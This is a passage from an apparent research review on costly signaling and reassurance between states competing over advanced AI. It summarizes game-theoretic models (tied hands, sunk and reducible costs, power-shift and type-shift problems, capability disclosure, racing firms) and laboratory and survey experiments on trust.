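Kydd's signal is costly because it exposes the sender to exploitation. Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two other ways states can make signals costly. A leader can *sink costs* by doing something expensive at once, such as mobilizing troops, or *tie hands* by making it costly to back down later, for example by issuing a public threat that voters would punish the leader for abandoning. According to Reiter's *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (2025), the economist Thomas Schelling developed the idea of tying hands in the 1950s, when the United States needed to convince others that it would go to war over distant interests.

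Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two kinds of costly signal differ both in when the sender bears the cost and in whether the cost depends on its later actions. The sender bears a sunk cost now, whatever it does afterwards, and a tied-hands cost later, only if it breaks its word. Varying timing and conditionality separately gives two more combinations, which Quek named installment costs and reducible costs.

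| | Cost doesn't depend on later conduct | Cost depends on later conduct |
|---|---|---|
| **Sender pays now** | Sunk cost | Reducible cost |
| **Sender pays later** | Installment cost | Tied hands |

An *installment cost* is a fixed expense that the sender will bear in the future. In Quek's example of an American nuclear base in an allied country, building the base is a sunk cost and running it is an installment cost. By Quek's figures, building nuclear weapons facilities at existing local airbases costs $384 million in total, while maintaining just one base with 20 warheads costs about $260 million a year. The sender cannot escape some future expenses but can choose to stop paying others. A government that invites foreign inspectors to its data centers, for instance, can send them home. To convince its rival that the inspections will continue, it would need to face some further penalty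 for ending them.

A *reducible cost* is one that the sender incurs now and can later recover, wholly or partly, by keeping its word. For example, a government that threatens war might build bomb shelters. They are expensive, but they make the threat more believable because the government would lose less in a war.

Real signals usually combine several kinds of cost. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy warned Americans that the blockade could mean "many months of sacrifice", which was an installment cost. He also evacuated military families from the American base at Guantanamo, which would reduce the human cost of a war. Soviet intelligence reported that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties. This report was among the last pieces of intelligence Khrushchev received before he wrote to propose a peaceful settlement.

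### Which costs can reassure a rival

Most of these examples concern threats. The four kinds of cost also apply to promises but have different effects, as a single round with the same payoffs shows.

Suppose a state can pay a sunk cost before the round begins, and security-seeking states will trust only a rival that has paid. Winning a security-seeking state's trust raises either type's payoff from 2 to 4. Another security-seeking state gains because both now hold back, while an expansionist state gains because it can now exploit its rival. Both types are willing to pay the same amount to be believed, so no sunk cost can separate them. A sunk cost would work only if exploitation were worth less than 4 to the expansionist state. If it were worth more, that state would be willing to pay more than the security-seeking one. Installment costs have the same weakness when the sender must pay them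 in any case. Patell and Guest (2026) argue in *Demonstrating Restraint* that both are poor ways for a state on course for overwhelming AI power to reassure others, because an aggressive state would gain more from calming its rivals than a restrained one would.

A state can instead tie its hands by pledging to hold back as long as its rival does, with a penalty for breaking the pledge. An honest state never suffers the penalty. An expansionist state would get 3 by keeping its word and 4 minus the penalty by cheating, so it keeps its word if the penalty is greater than 1. Both types would then make the pledge, so it reveals nothing about their aims, but the rival can still rely on it if it believes that the penalty is real and large enough. For AI, Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could publicly vow to use powerful AI only in ways that do not undermine other countries' sovereignty.

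A reducible cost can bind a state in the same way without relying on anyone's anger. Patell and Guest propose that the United States could place assets in escrow, which it would recover if it kept a commitment to restraint and forfeit if it did not. With the payoffs used here, a deposit worth more than 1 would be enough. Patell and Guest acknowledge that governments have little experience with such arrangements, and that the deposit would have to be worth more than an aggressive state thought it could gain by cheating.

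CSET gives an AI example of each of the four costs. Governments could tie their hands by publicly promising to test their models, sink costs by building testing facilities, incur installment costs by accounting for the chips in data centers, and take on reducible costs by investing in more interpretable models. All of these are costly, but several would be as useful to an expansionist state as to a security-seeking one. A state that wanted to dominate others would also want test facilities and models it could understand, if only to keep control of its own systems. Chip accounting could be more revealing if it let a rival see when a large training run starts, since an expansionist state has more reason to hide one.

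### Why promises are harder to prove than threats

*Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) compares two situations in which states want rivals to believe opposite things. In coercive bargaining, a state wants its rival to believe that it would fight over something they both want, so it has reason to exaggerate their differences, whereas in reassurance it has reason to hide them. Yoder argues that reassurance is generally harder, and that earlier models overlooked some of the obstacles to it.

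A state has a reason to reassure its rival only if the rival could otherwise protect itself in ways that hurt the state. China has such a reason in AI because the United States can tighten its restrictions on advanced chips. Patell and Guest think the United States also has a reason, even as the leader, because a government that feared American AI enough might take extreme preventive action, which they say could include war.

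#### Rising powers have reason to pretend

A rising state that wants to overturn the existing order does best to behave well while it is weak, because stronger states may stop its rise if it reveals its aims too early. Yoder uses this to explain why American observers found it so hard to judge China's intentions in the early 2000s. China had shown no significant wish to revise the international order, but a hostile China would have cooperated too, since cooperation helped it avoid containment and keep growing. The United States responded by hedging. Threats are different, because a rising state that is willing to fight today will be even more willing when it is stronger.

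In Kydd's game, rising power works like a larger second round. A first step that once looked substantial becomes a small share of the total, so an expansionist state becomes more willing to copy it. But Yoder notes that in many models the greediest states reveal themselves at once, because they would rather fight for what they want than wait.

A trailing AI power that is catching up fits Yoder's description of a rising power. It might join safety talks or accept limits because it wants a safer world, or because it wants access to chips until it no longer needs them. A leader can also be a rising power if it expects its AI to help build better AI and widen its lead. Patell and Guest warn that an aggressive leader could make a show of restraint until it had overwhelming power, then break its promises. If Washington believes that China is catching up while Beijing believes that the American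 lead will grow, each sees the other as the rising side and has reason to discount its good behavior.

Yoder mentions two ways for the declining side to make pretending less attractive. It can impose limited containment however the rising state behaves. An expansionist state then gains less by acting friendly, because it will meet some opposition anyway. The declining side can also withdraw from a region and see what the rising state does with its new freedom. In AI, the first approach might mean keeping moderate chip controls regardless of China's conduct, and the second might mean relaxing controls in one area where misuse would do little harm. Keeping controls regardless of conduct would also hurt a security-seeking China, which might take them as evidence of American hostility.

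#### Honest states also pay

A leader who publicly threatens war and means it loses nothing by tying their hands, because only bluffers face the penalty for backing down. Yoder finds few reassurance signals that sincere states can send without loss. A state that cuts its forces ties its hands by making it harder to attack, but it also becomes more vulnerable to its rival and to third parties. Security-seeking states may therefore send only weak signals, which expansionist states can copy with little sacrifice.

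A leading AI power that paused its training runs would give up revenue and lose some of its advantage over every competitor, including any that had promised nothing. A trailing power that paused would lose its chance to catch up, and it might expose secrets or weaknesses if it opened its data centers to inspectors. Both would face these losses and risks even if neither wanted to dominate anyone.

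Yoder adds that an arms control agreement reveals a state's good intentions only if the terms favor its rival, because an expansionist state would also sign an agreement that favored itself. A treaty freezing AI at present levels would lock in the leader's advantage, so the leader would reveal little by signing. The trailing side would reveal more, unless it planned to cheat. To reveal as much, the leader would have to accept terms that let its rival narrow the gap, and a government that doubts its rival's intentions would be reluctant to do that.

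Public opinion may not supply the missing penalty for breaking a promise. Kydd once suggested that leaders could tie their hands by publicly embracing a pacifist ideology. Yoder replies that this would also restrict their dealings with hostile third parties. Hawkish voters are unlikely to punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, and Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would do so if the breach seemed to benefit the United States. Allies might object to the change of course, but their objections matter only if they could credibly threaten to leave.

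#### One act can have several motives

A state's conduct may reveal what it wants on one issue without revealing what it wants on the issue that most worries its rival. Yoder gives four possible motives for China's push to control the South China Sea: natural resources, regional military power, control of shipping, and national identity. The United States has much less to fear from the resource and identity motives than from the other two, so China has reason to stress identity whatever its true motive. Nazi Germany used a similar excuse in the 1930s, when it presented its expansion as the reunification of ethnic Germans.

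Hostile behavior can be just as misleading. In the late nineteenth century, the United States and Britain clashed repeatedly in the Western Hemisphere. Once those disputes were settled in America's favor, the two countries turned out to largely agree on the broader issues that mattered most to Britain.

States making threats have less reason to hide their priorities, because they want concessions on the issues they care about most. In the 1960s, the United States admitted that it would back down over Czechoslovakia, which made its commitment to Berlin more believable.

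The leading power in AI could restrict chip exports to keep chips from a rival's military, to protect its own companies, or to stop the rival from ever catching up. A trailing power could release free models to win customers, to undercut the leading power's companies, or to share the benefits of the technology. Each government has reason to claim the least alarming motive, and its rival has reason to suspect the worst one. A signal would be clearer if it suited only one of these purposes. For example, chip controls that exempted civilian uses would fit a narrow military aim better than a plan to hold back the rival's whole economy, although the leading power would then have to keep civilian chips out of military hands.

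Governments often need to threaten and reassure at the same time. Schelling pointed out that "stop or I'll shoot" works only if the target believes that stopping will prevent the shot. Yoder describes how China once played down the urgency of reunification with Taiwan but now advertises its willingness to fight over the island. If China also tried to reassure Washington about AI, it would want to seem harmless there while still looking immovable on Taiwan. American officials might then judge its offer on AI partly by its conduct around Taiwan, even if the two were largely unrelated.

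## Formal models: why very powerful AI makes reassurance harder

In Kydd's game, two wary states can build trust if the first step puts enough of the stake at risk. That becomes harder if the stake is about to grow enormously. Several American companies are trying to build AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental work. A government that controlled such systems before anyone else might gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning enough power to impose its will on rivals and keep doing so. Experts disagree about whether AI could provide this. Patell and Guest built a model that assumes it will, to study whether a state about to gain such power could persuade a frightened rival not to attack first.

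### The model

State A, which stands for the United States, will soon have a decisive strategic advantage over State B. Only A knows whether it is security-seeking or expansionist. A first chooses whether to send a signal of cost m. B sees A's choice and decides whether to start a preventive war, which would stop A before it becomes dominant. If B does not attack, A gains its advantage and decides whether to exploit it by threatening B's survival.

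War costs each side c. If there is no war and A leaves B alone, both get 0. If A uses its advantage to dominate B, B loses V_B, which is more than c, so B would rather fight now than be dominated later. An expansionist A gains V_D from dominating B, while a security-seeking A gains nothing.

As an example with invented numbers, let c be 4, V_D be 10 and V_B be 40. If A sends no signal, B attacks if it thinks the chance that A is expansionist is above 10 percent. At exactly 10 percent, B's expected loss from not attacking is 10 percent of 40, or 4, which equals its loss from war.

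The next table gives an expansionist A's payoffs after sending each of the four kinds of signal. A security-seeking A's payoffs are the same, except that V_D is 0.

| Signal | B attacks | A exploits its advantage | A leaves B alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | −c | V_D − m | 0 |
| Sunk cost | −c − m | V_D − m | −m |
| Installment cost | −c | V_D − m | −m |
| Reducible cost | −c − m | V_D − m | 0 |

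### Why no signal separates the types

A promise of restraint that ties A's hands, with a penalty of m for breaking it, cannot separate the types. If only a security-seeking A made the promise, B would trust any A that promised and attack any A that did not. An expansionist A would then get −4 by staying silent. By promising, it would avoid the war and could later either exploit B, for 10 − m, or leave B alone, for 0. It would get at least 0 however large the penalty was, so it would promise too.

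The promise can still protect B. Once an expansionist A has its advantage, it gets 10 − m from breaking its promise and 0 from keeping it, so it keeps the promise if m is at least 10. If the penalty is only 9, an expansionist A makes the promise, later breaks it, and gains 1. In general, tying hands works only if m is at least V_D. A reducible cost, such as a deposit that A forfeits if it exploits B, must meet the same condition, and A also loses the deposit if B attacks anyway.

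Sunk costs fail for a different reason. An expansionist A gets 10 − m if it signals and −4 if it doesn't, so only a cost of at least 14 would stop it from copying the signal. A security-seeking A gets −m if it signals and −4 if it doesn't, so it will accept a cost of at most 4. No cost meets both conditions, and changing the numbers wouldn't help, because peace is worth V_D + c to an expansionist A and only c to a security-seeking one. The same argument rules out installment costs.

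The two types of government separate again if an expansionist A would suffer a loss, r, from gaining its advantage and leaving it unused. Patell and Guest reason that B might then build powerful AI of its own, and that an expansionist government might fear this more than a security-seeking one would. An expansionist A that made the promise would get V_D − m by breaking it or −r by keeping it. It would prefer an immediate war to both if m is at least V_D + c and r is at least c. In the example, this requires a penalty of at least 14 and a loss of at least 4. Only a security-seeking A would then make the promise. A deposit works the same way, but sunk and installment costs still do not separate the types.

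This assumption describes an unusual government that would choose war today over holding supreme power it had promised not to use. B would also learn from A's silence alone that A was expansionist, and would attack. In this version of the model, even a perfect signal prevents war only when A is security-seeking.

### The power shift problem

A penalty has to outweigh the gains from dominance when A could seize them. Patell and Guest call this the *power shift problem*. A deposit equal to 10 percent of today's economy would be only 1 percent of an economy that AI had made ten times larger. Damage to a country's reputation may also matter less, because states usually punish a broken promise in their later dealings with the country that broke it, and a dominant country could ignore them. Patell and Guest think some deterrent would remain, because a government might prefer leading a prosperous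 world to ruling a resentful one, but they doubt it would be enough.

The same growth weakens the first step in Kydd's game. At 50 percent trust, that step had to risk at least 40 percent of the total stake to deter copying. If two states agree on a first step that risks one unit, that unit becomes a smaller share of the total stake as what follows grows more important.

| Stake in the second round | Share risked first | Would an expansionist state copy the first step? |
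|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | No |
| 2 | 33% | Yes |
| 9 | 10% | Yes |
| 99 | 1% | Yes |

To deter copying, the first step must risk at least two-thirds as much as everything that comes after it. A three-month limit on training runs might risk that much if the two sides were competing over next year's sales or weapons, but it could not if the winner would dominate the loser permanently.

In Kydd's game, very small first steps can still be convincing when exploitation is ruinous, but only because an expansionist state that pretends to be benign risks being exploited itself. A state that is sure to win the AI race does not face that risk, so it can pretend more safely than either player in the game.

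### The type shift problem

B must also consider who will govern A when A gains the advantage. Elections and coups replace leaders, and leaders who stay may change their minds, perhaps because dominance has become achievable. Patell and Guest call this the *type shift problem*.

Let p be the chance that a security-seeking A becomes expansionist before it gains its advantage. Even if B is certain that A is security-seeking today, B expects to lose p × V_B by waiting. B therefore attacks if p exceeds c/V_B, which is 10 percent in the example. If A had a 4 percent chance of turning expansionist each year, B would tolerate a wait of two years but not three.

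Patell and Guest present this as a way for tied hands to fail, but their calculation must also assume that the new leaders value dominance more than the existing penalty or can cancel it. Otherwise, a penalty of at least V_D would restrain an expansionist government whether it had always been expansionist or had just become so. A penalty therefore has to be large enough to restrain the most ambitious government that might inherit the advantage, and hard for that government to remove. A signal that only reveals the present government's aims does not protect against a change of leadership.

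### When rivals doubt that dominance is possible

Patell and Guest reply that these problems are worst when B is certain what is coming, and that real rivals are uncertain. A foreign government may doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that the United States would use one to threaten other countries' survival. The foreign government may also expect to catch up, in which case American promises need to hold only until it does. They argue that partial reassurance might be enough to prevent a war under these conditions.

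To test this, we can extend the model by supposing that B puts each of the three doubtful claims at 50 percent and treats them as independent. B then sees a 12.5 percent chance of being dominated, and it gains by attacking if that chance is above 10 percent. If its estimate of the chance that the United States would exploit an advantage fell from 50 to 40 percent, the overall risk would fall to 10 percent. B would then no longer gain by attacking, even though it would still be far from trusting the United States.

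A sunk cost could not produce even this small change. Doubt about whether dominance is possible reduces what an expansionist A expects to gain from peace, but it still values peace more than a security-seeking A does, so it would still copy the signal. A penalty could reassure B more if expansionist governments differ in how much they want dominance. A penalty of 8 would restrain a government that valued dominance at 5, but not one that valued it at 10. If B thought a fifth of expansionist governments valued dominance at 5 and the rest at 10, the penalty would lower its estimate of the chance that A would seek dominance from 50 to 40 percent.

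So the reply holds for some signals, but it also depends on how B compares war with domination. If V_B were 400 instead of 40, B would attack at any risk above 1 percent. To avoid an attack, B's estimate of the chance that the United States would exploit an advantage would have to fall from 50 to 4 percent. A government that thinks its country's survival is at stake may well reason this way, although a war between nuclear powers could be nearly as bad as the domination it was meant to prevent.

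An attempt at reassurance might also remove one of the doubts that led B to wait. Patell and Guest acknowledge that new American rules for secret AI weapons could suggest that such weapons are coming. If the rules lowered B's estimate of American hostility from 50 to 40 percent but raised its estimate that the United States would gain the advantage from 50 to 70 percent, the overall risk would rise to 14 percent, and B would have more reason to attack despite its better opinion of American intentions.

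### Disclosing capabilities

Governments could try to calm a race by revealing how advanced their technology is, without trying to prove what they intend to do with it. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, examined whether this would make a disaster less likely. In their model, two states start with different research capabilities, and each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Any increase in a state's safety level lowers its performance in the race by the same amount. The winner then uses the technology, which works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster that harms both states equally.

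In the model, winning is worth 1 to a state and a disaster is worth 0. If its rival wins without a disaster, the state gets 1 minus the *enmity* between them. At an enmity of 0.9, a safe victory for the rival is worth only 0.1, so a state will take large risks to avoid it. The race's *decisiveness* is how reliably the better performer wins. A state that performs half a point better than its rival wins 73 percent of the time when decisiveness is 2 and 95 percent of the time when it is 6, so states have much more to gain from cutting corners on safety when decisiveness is high.

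If each state knows only its own capability, the weaker ones take the most risk because they assume they are behind. Disclosure can make a weaker state's race with a rival less dangerous by showing that the two are far apart. The leader can then be careful, and the laggard gains little from being reckless. But if disclosure shows that the two are close, both cut safety to get ahead. In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, and with enmity at 0.9, a leader 0.9 points ahead takes no risk, one 0.45 ahead accepts a 50 percent chance of disaster, and one only 0.09 ahead accepts a 90 percent chance.

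Which effect is stronger depends on decisiveness. In the main example, disclosure makes disaster less likely until decisiveness reaches about 6, and more likely beyond that. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that decisiveness is hard to measure in a real race, so governments could not easily tell whether they were above or below the threshold. They suggest that it tends to be low early in research and to rise as success gets closer. A government that believes a lead of a few months in AI would settle everything believes the race is highly decisive, and in such a race disclosure between close rivals could be dangerous.

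Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with examples from the Cold War. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly in response. When it discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Reliable information might have prevented some of that buildup. In the case of Sputnik, also launched in 1957, information sped up the competition. President Eisenhower had not treated the American satellite program as urgent, but Sputnik showed American leaders that the Soviet program was ahead, and the United States launched a satellite less than four months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to show how their model works, so they are not an independent test of it.

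Disclosure in this model gives a state no information about its rival's aims. Both states know the level of enmity between them from the start, and neither can change it. But lower enmity never makes the race more dangerous, whether capabilities are secret or public. Since enmity partly reflects how much harm a rival's victory would do, a state that came to believe its rival would not exploit a victory should behave as though enmity had fallen. Successful reassurance about intentions would therefore reduce the danger or leave it unchanged, while openness about capabilities could increase it.

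### Warnings that reveal progress

Information about danger and information about capability can be hard to separate. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Anthropic thereby warned people who needed to protect their systems, but also told competitors what it had built. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models this problem for AI companies. Public records do not establish whether Anthropic's warning changed any competitor's plans.

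In Ding's model, a company that finds proof of a dangerous capability can publish it or keep quiet. A published warning gives a competitor another reason to be careful, because the hazard is real, but also a reason to hurry, because companies that find such hazards tend to be more advanced. Suppose 60 percent of companies with such proof are advanced, and the competitor benefits from speeding up only if the sender is more than 50 percent likely to be advanced. If every company with proof published, the competitor would speed up after every warning. Advanced companies have the most to lose from this, so they keep quiet more often than less advanced ones. In equilibrium, a warning implies only a 50 percent chance that its sender is advanced, and the competitor sometimes speeds up.

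Rewarding companies for publishing can then have a hidden drawback. Within this range, doubling the reward doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that each warning makes the competitor speed up, so the competitor speeds up four times as often. An observer who looked only at the warnings would see no change in how advanced their senders were.

Ding also finds that voluntary warnings reduce the overall risk of an accident, even after allowing for the competitor's response, if a company's only reward for publishing them is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too. A company that expected its warning to increase that risk would not publish it. Outside rewards can make it profitable to publish a warning that does more harm than good. A government that told a rival about a dangerous AI capability would face a similar problem, since the rival could take the warning as a sign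 that the government was ahead.

### Seeing whether a rival has slowed down

Secrecy can also undermine an agreement between developers who don't doubt each other's aims. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a steady rate. If either firm gets ahead of safety research, both face a risk of disaster. At moderate levels of risk, the firms may race, or both may keep pace with safety research because each expects the other to.

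The firms can then hide new models until they release them. A firm that breaks the arrangement can build a lead before its rival notices, and a longer delay allows a larger lead. If the risk is low, restraint fails however short the delay is. At moderate risk, restraint survives only if the delay is short enough, and if the risk is high enough, it survives any delay. Fudenberg and Koh wrote the model for companies but think it might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

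Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), combines slow detection with doubt about the rival's type. In the model, each firm would stop for good if it knew the other would too, but the other might be a type that never stops. If trust is low, both race until disaster strikes. If trust is moderate, they may stop at once or race to disaster, depending on what each expects. If trust is high, two firms that are both willing to stop are very unlikely to race forever.

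Better monitoring does not always help these firms. A firm that can quickly see when its rival has stopped has less reason to stop first, because it loses little by waiting for proof. At moderate levels of trust, faster detection can therefore make an immediate stop impossible to sustain. A firm can stop first and count on its rival to follow only once detection becomes even faster.

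## Laboratory and survey experiments on reassurance

Game theorists can prove that a well-chosen first step would reassure a rational rival, but not that real people would take such a step or believe one. Researchers have tested whether they do in laboratory games, where players' earnings depend on their own and their partners' choices, and in survey experiments, where people read different versions of a story about a foreign country and then judge how it will behave. Very little of this work concerns AI.

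### Playing the reassurance game for money

Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, play Kydd's two-round game in a laboratory at Purdue University. A computer paired the players at random and gave each one either security-seeking or expansionist payoffs. The second-round payoffs were as follows.

| The player's choice | The partner's choice | Security-seeking player gets | Expansionist player gets |
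|---|---|---|---|
| Restrain | Restrain | $1.00 | $0.67 |
| Race | Restrain | $0.67 | $1.00 |
| Race | Race | $0.33 | $0.33 |
| Restrain | Race | $0 | $0 |

With these payoffs, the trust threshold for a single round is 50 percent. Players knew their own type and the chance that their partner was security-seeking, which was one-third, one-half or two-thirds. The first round used the same payoffs multiplied by a number between 0.2 and 2, so it made up 17 to 67 percent of the total stake. Each player then saw what their partner had done, guessed the partner's type for a 50-cent prize, and said how confident they were in the guess. After the second round, the computer paired everyone again. Each of the 18 sessions lasted 24 to 43 games.

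Yoder and Haynes chose conditions that favored cooperation, reasoning that a theory that fails an easy test is probably wrong. In 17 of the 18 combinations of trust and first-round stakes, the model predicted that security-seeking players would restrain themselves in the first round. In 14, it predicted that two such players would always both hold back in the second.

The players responded to the size of the first step much as Kydd's theory says they should. Fewer than 60 percent of the players who held back were security-seeking when the first round mattered least, compared with nearly 85 percent when it mattered most. Players seemed to understand this, because their trust rose more when a partner had held back at higher stakes. But security-seeking players were also less willing to take a large first step, so pairs of them did best when the first step was moderate.

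Even so, these pairs succeeded much less often than the model predicted. Across all levels of trust, the best rate of joint restraint in the second round was just over 40 percent. When trust was two-thirds, the best rate was 54 percent, where the model predicted 100 percent. When trust was one-third, 60 to 80 percent of security-seeking pairs failed even with a moderate first step. A pair succeeds only if both players hold back, so many pairs can fail even when individual players are only moderately cautious. If each player independently held back a little under three-quarters of the time, only about half of the pairs would succeed.

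Low trust was a serious obstacle to reassurance in the laboratory, contrary to Kydd's conclusion that security-seeking states can overcome any level of mistrust. Yoder and Haynes find this unsurprising, because the range of suitable first steps narrows as trust falls. Students would have had to find a step within that narrow range by intuition.

Yoder and Haynes attribute much of the shortfall to excessive pessimism. They identified the conditions in which a security-seeking player would have earned more by holding back first, given how the other students actually played. Security-seeking players still raced 43 percent of the time in those conditions. In one condition with high trust, for example, first-round restraint earned an average of $0.91, while racing earned $0.65.

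The players who raced in these conditions also learned less from their partner's behavior. When their partner held back, their trust rose by 19 percentage points, compared with 25 among players who had held back themselves. They guessed their partner's type correctly 65 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for the others. Yoder and Haynes conclude that some people assume the worst by temperament, and that offensive realism may describe how such people behave. Dislike of risk may also have contributed. Because players stated their beliefs only after the first round, some may have been justifying a choice they had already made.

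### From 33 cents to national survival

A student who held back in the second round while their partner raced earned 33 cents less than if both had raced. A government that fears permanent domination has far more to lose, which raises its trust threshold. The students also knew the exact odds that their partner was security-seeking, saw the partner's first move without error, and were no weaker in the second round if the partner had exploited them in the first. AI rivals can't count on any of these conditions. In these respects, the experiment probably overstates how easily restraint would reassure an AI rival.

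In the experiment, first-round restraint revealed least about a player's intentions when the first round was one-fifth as important as the second, the most lopsided condition tested. A brief pause before a contest for lasting dominance would be far more lopsided, so it might reveal even less. Expansionist students pretended to be benign less often than the model predicted, perhaps because a few extra cents weren't worth the trouble. A government with years to plan might be more patient, and its restraint would then be less reliable evidence of benign intentions than the students' was.

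Governments also have some advantages over the students, who could not talk to each other and had only one chance to show restraint before the final choice. Governments can explain their actions, admit inspectors and show restraint many times. Yoder and Haynes add that policymakers may reason more carefully than students and so might behave more as the model predicts. If AI competition is a long series of contests of similar importance, these advantages could make reassurance easier than it was in the laboratory.

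### Which costs people find convincing

The laboratory game tested one kind of costly signal, the kind that exposes the sender to exploitation. Quek tested the four other kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults recruited online in December 2017. All of them read that Country X was threatening war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each also read that the threat involved one of the four kinds of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". They then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

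The table gives the average ratings. The last column shows how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one between the ratings of the costless and high-cost threats.

| Kind of cost | Costless | Low cost | High cost | Probability of such a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 | less than 0.1% |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 | 3.5% |
| Installment cost | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 | 14.7% |
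| Reducible cost | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 | less than 0.1% |

For three of the four kinds, a low cost was no more convincing than no cost. Quek thinks that a low-cost signal may suggest that the sender is unwilling to pay for a stronger one. With the fourth kind, reducible costs, even a low cost made the threat more believable, possibly because people expect a country to do what will get its money back.

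The wording of the scenarios evidently influenced people's ratings a good deal. A cost of zero is the same whatever it is called, so the four groups in the first column were judging essentially the same threat, yet their average ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. That 1.34-point gap is larger than the effect of a high cost in any row except the last. Comparisons within a row are therefore safer than comparisons between rows, and it would be unwise to conclude from the table that reducible costs work best.

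Quek's experiment also concerned threats, and people could go wrong by judging promises the same way. A large sunk cost can be good evidence that a country means its threat, but an expansionist state may spend as much as a security-seeking one to win a rival's trust. People who take any large expense as proof of sincerity could therefore be reassured by an AI signal that either type of state would send. They would then trust too much, whereas the students in the reassurance game mostly trusted too little.

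People may be less impressed by sunk costs when they have something at stake themselves. In earlier games that Quek had people play for money, players with stronger resolve were more likely to sink costs, but sinking costs did not change how likely the threatened players were to back down.

### A record of keeping promises

A state's past conduct may also give others reason to believe its promises. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro tested this in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, using a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans in March 2018. Respondents read about an imagined crisis in 2025 in which China demands that the United States recognize its claim to islands that Japan administers. China's leader threatens to take action if the United States refuses and promises peaceful relations if it agrees. Versions of the story differed in whether China had kept a territorial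 deal with Vietnam for five years or had pressed Vietnam for further concessions, and in whether China or the United States had the stronger forces in the region.

Respondents then judged whether China would leave American forces in the region alone if the United States gave way. On a scale from 0 to 4, their average confidence was 1.72 when China had pressed Vietnam for more and 2.06 when it had kept the deal. The effect is probably real but modest, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.19 to 0.49. China's record explained less than 2 percent of the variation in people's answers, and even a good record raised average confidence only to about the middle of the scale. A good record also made respondents about 13 percent less willing to resist China's demand.

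Military superiority made China's threat 0.40 points more believable and its promise 0.18 points less believable. Cebul and colleagues argue that a strong state needs a reputation for restraint more than a weak one does, because it has more reason to come back with new demands. The leading power in AI may face the same difficulty, because a growing lead would make its promises both more important and harder to believe. In the experiment, a good record seemed to help a stronger China about as much as a weaker one, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizable difference. The advantage in the experiment, regional naval superiority, is also much smaller than the one some governments fear from AI.

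The two versions of China's record differed both in how aggressive China had been and in whether it had kept its word. An experiment with 1,515 American adults in May 2024 separated these two factors. All participants read that either China or Japan had announced a massive military buildup in the 2030s, but only half read that the buildup departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. This information reduced the share of people who said they would probably believe the country's future commitments by 18 percentage points for China and 5 points for Japan, an American ally. The drop for Japan could be due to chance.

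A rival that makes a public promise about AI may therefore have more reputation to lose by breaking it than an ally would. The penalty may still be light, since news of China's broken commitment did not clearly reduce people's willingness to work with its government.

A leader who breaks a promise may also lose public support at home, but the evidence is mixed. In *Backing Out or Backing In?*, Levy, McKoy and colleagues asked Americans about a president who promises to stay out of a foreign conflict and then enters it. Respondents disapproved of the broken promise, but other researchers repeated the experiment in 2023 and did not find this effect.

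A domestic penalty for breaking promises reassures a rival only if the rival expects it. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* reports an experiment in which 1,404 Americans judged a foreign leader who had threatened their country. They expected the leader to lose support at home for backing down, and they expected this as much of a dictator as of a democratic leader. If people judge promises as they judge threats, Americans could find a Chinese leader's promise about as credible as an elected leader's. But it has yet to be shown that they do, and Americans could expect a penalty that Chinese leaders know they will never face.

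### How officials and experts read Chinese reassurance

Ordinary citizens don't decide whether to trust a rival government. In December 2022, Lin and Ralston (2026), in *The Elusive Consensus*, surveyed people closer to the decision, including 255 policymakers from the Bush, Obama and first Trump administrations, 231 think tank researchers and 789 academics. They also surveyed 1,931 members of the public. Respondents rated, on a scale from 0 to 6, how threatening the Belt and Road Initiative, China's program of building ports, railways and other infrastructure abroad, was to the United States.

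Everyone read that China's foreign minister had called concerns about the program overstated. One group read nothing more, while the others also read one of three arguments: that China was waiving and restructuring African countries' debts, that the program would benefit everyone, or that China was only doing what the United States did and deserved fair treatment.

Of the three messages, the offer of debt relief is closest to the costly signals in the formal models. Critics accuse China of using debt to gain control of ports and other assets. If they are right, forgiving the debts would mean giving up leverage as well as money, so an expansionist China would have more reason to avoid it. Think tank researchers who read about debt relief rated the program half a point less threatening. None of the three messages reassured policymakers, who saw the program as much more threatening than the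 other groups did.

China's appeals to fairness made both policymakers and the public feel more threatened, by about 0.23 points. Lin and Ralston suggest that people who do not see a country as an equal may hear its request for fairness as a demand for too much. Beijing's complaint that AI restrictions could keep it from catching up is also an appeal to fairness, and might provoke a similar reaction. The argument about shared benefits lowered the perceived threat by about half a point among Republican experts, security specialists and East Asia specialists.

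These results are suggestive at best. If the policymakers were evenly divided, only about 64 of them read each message, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate effect. Lin and Ralston also compared many groups across three messages, so some differences will appear by chance. It is also unclear whether officials generally respond differently from the public. Quek cites an experiment in which a very senior group reacted to costly signals much as a national sample did.

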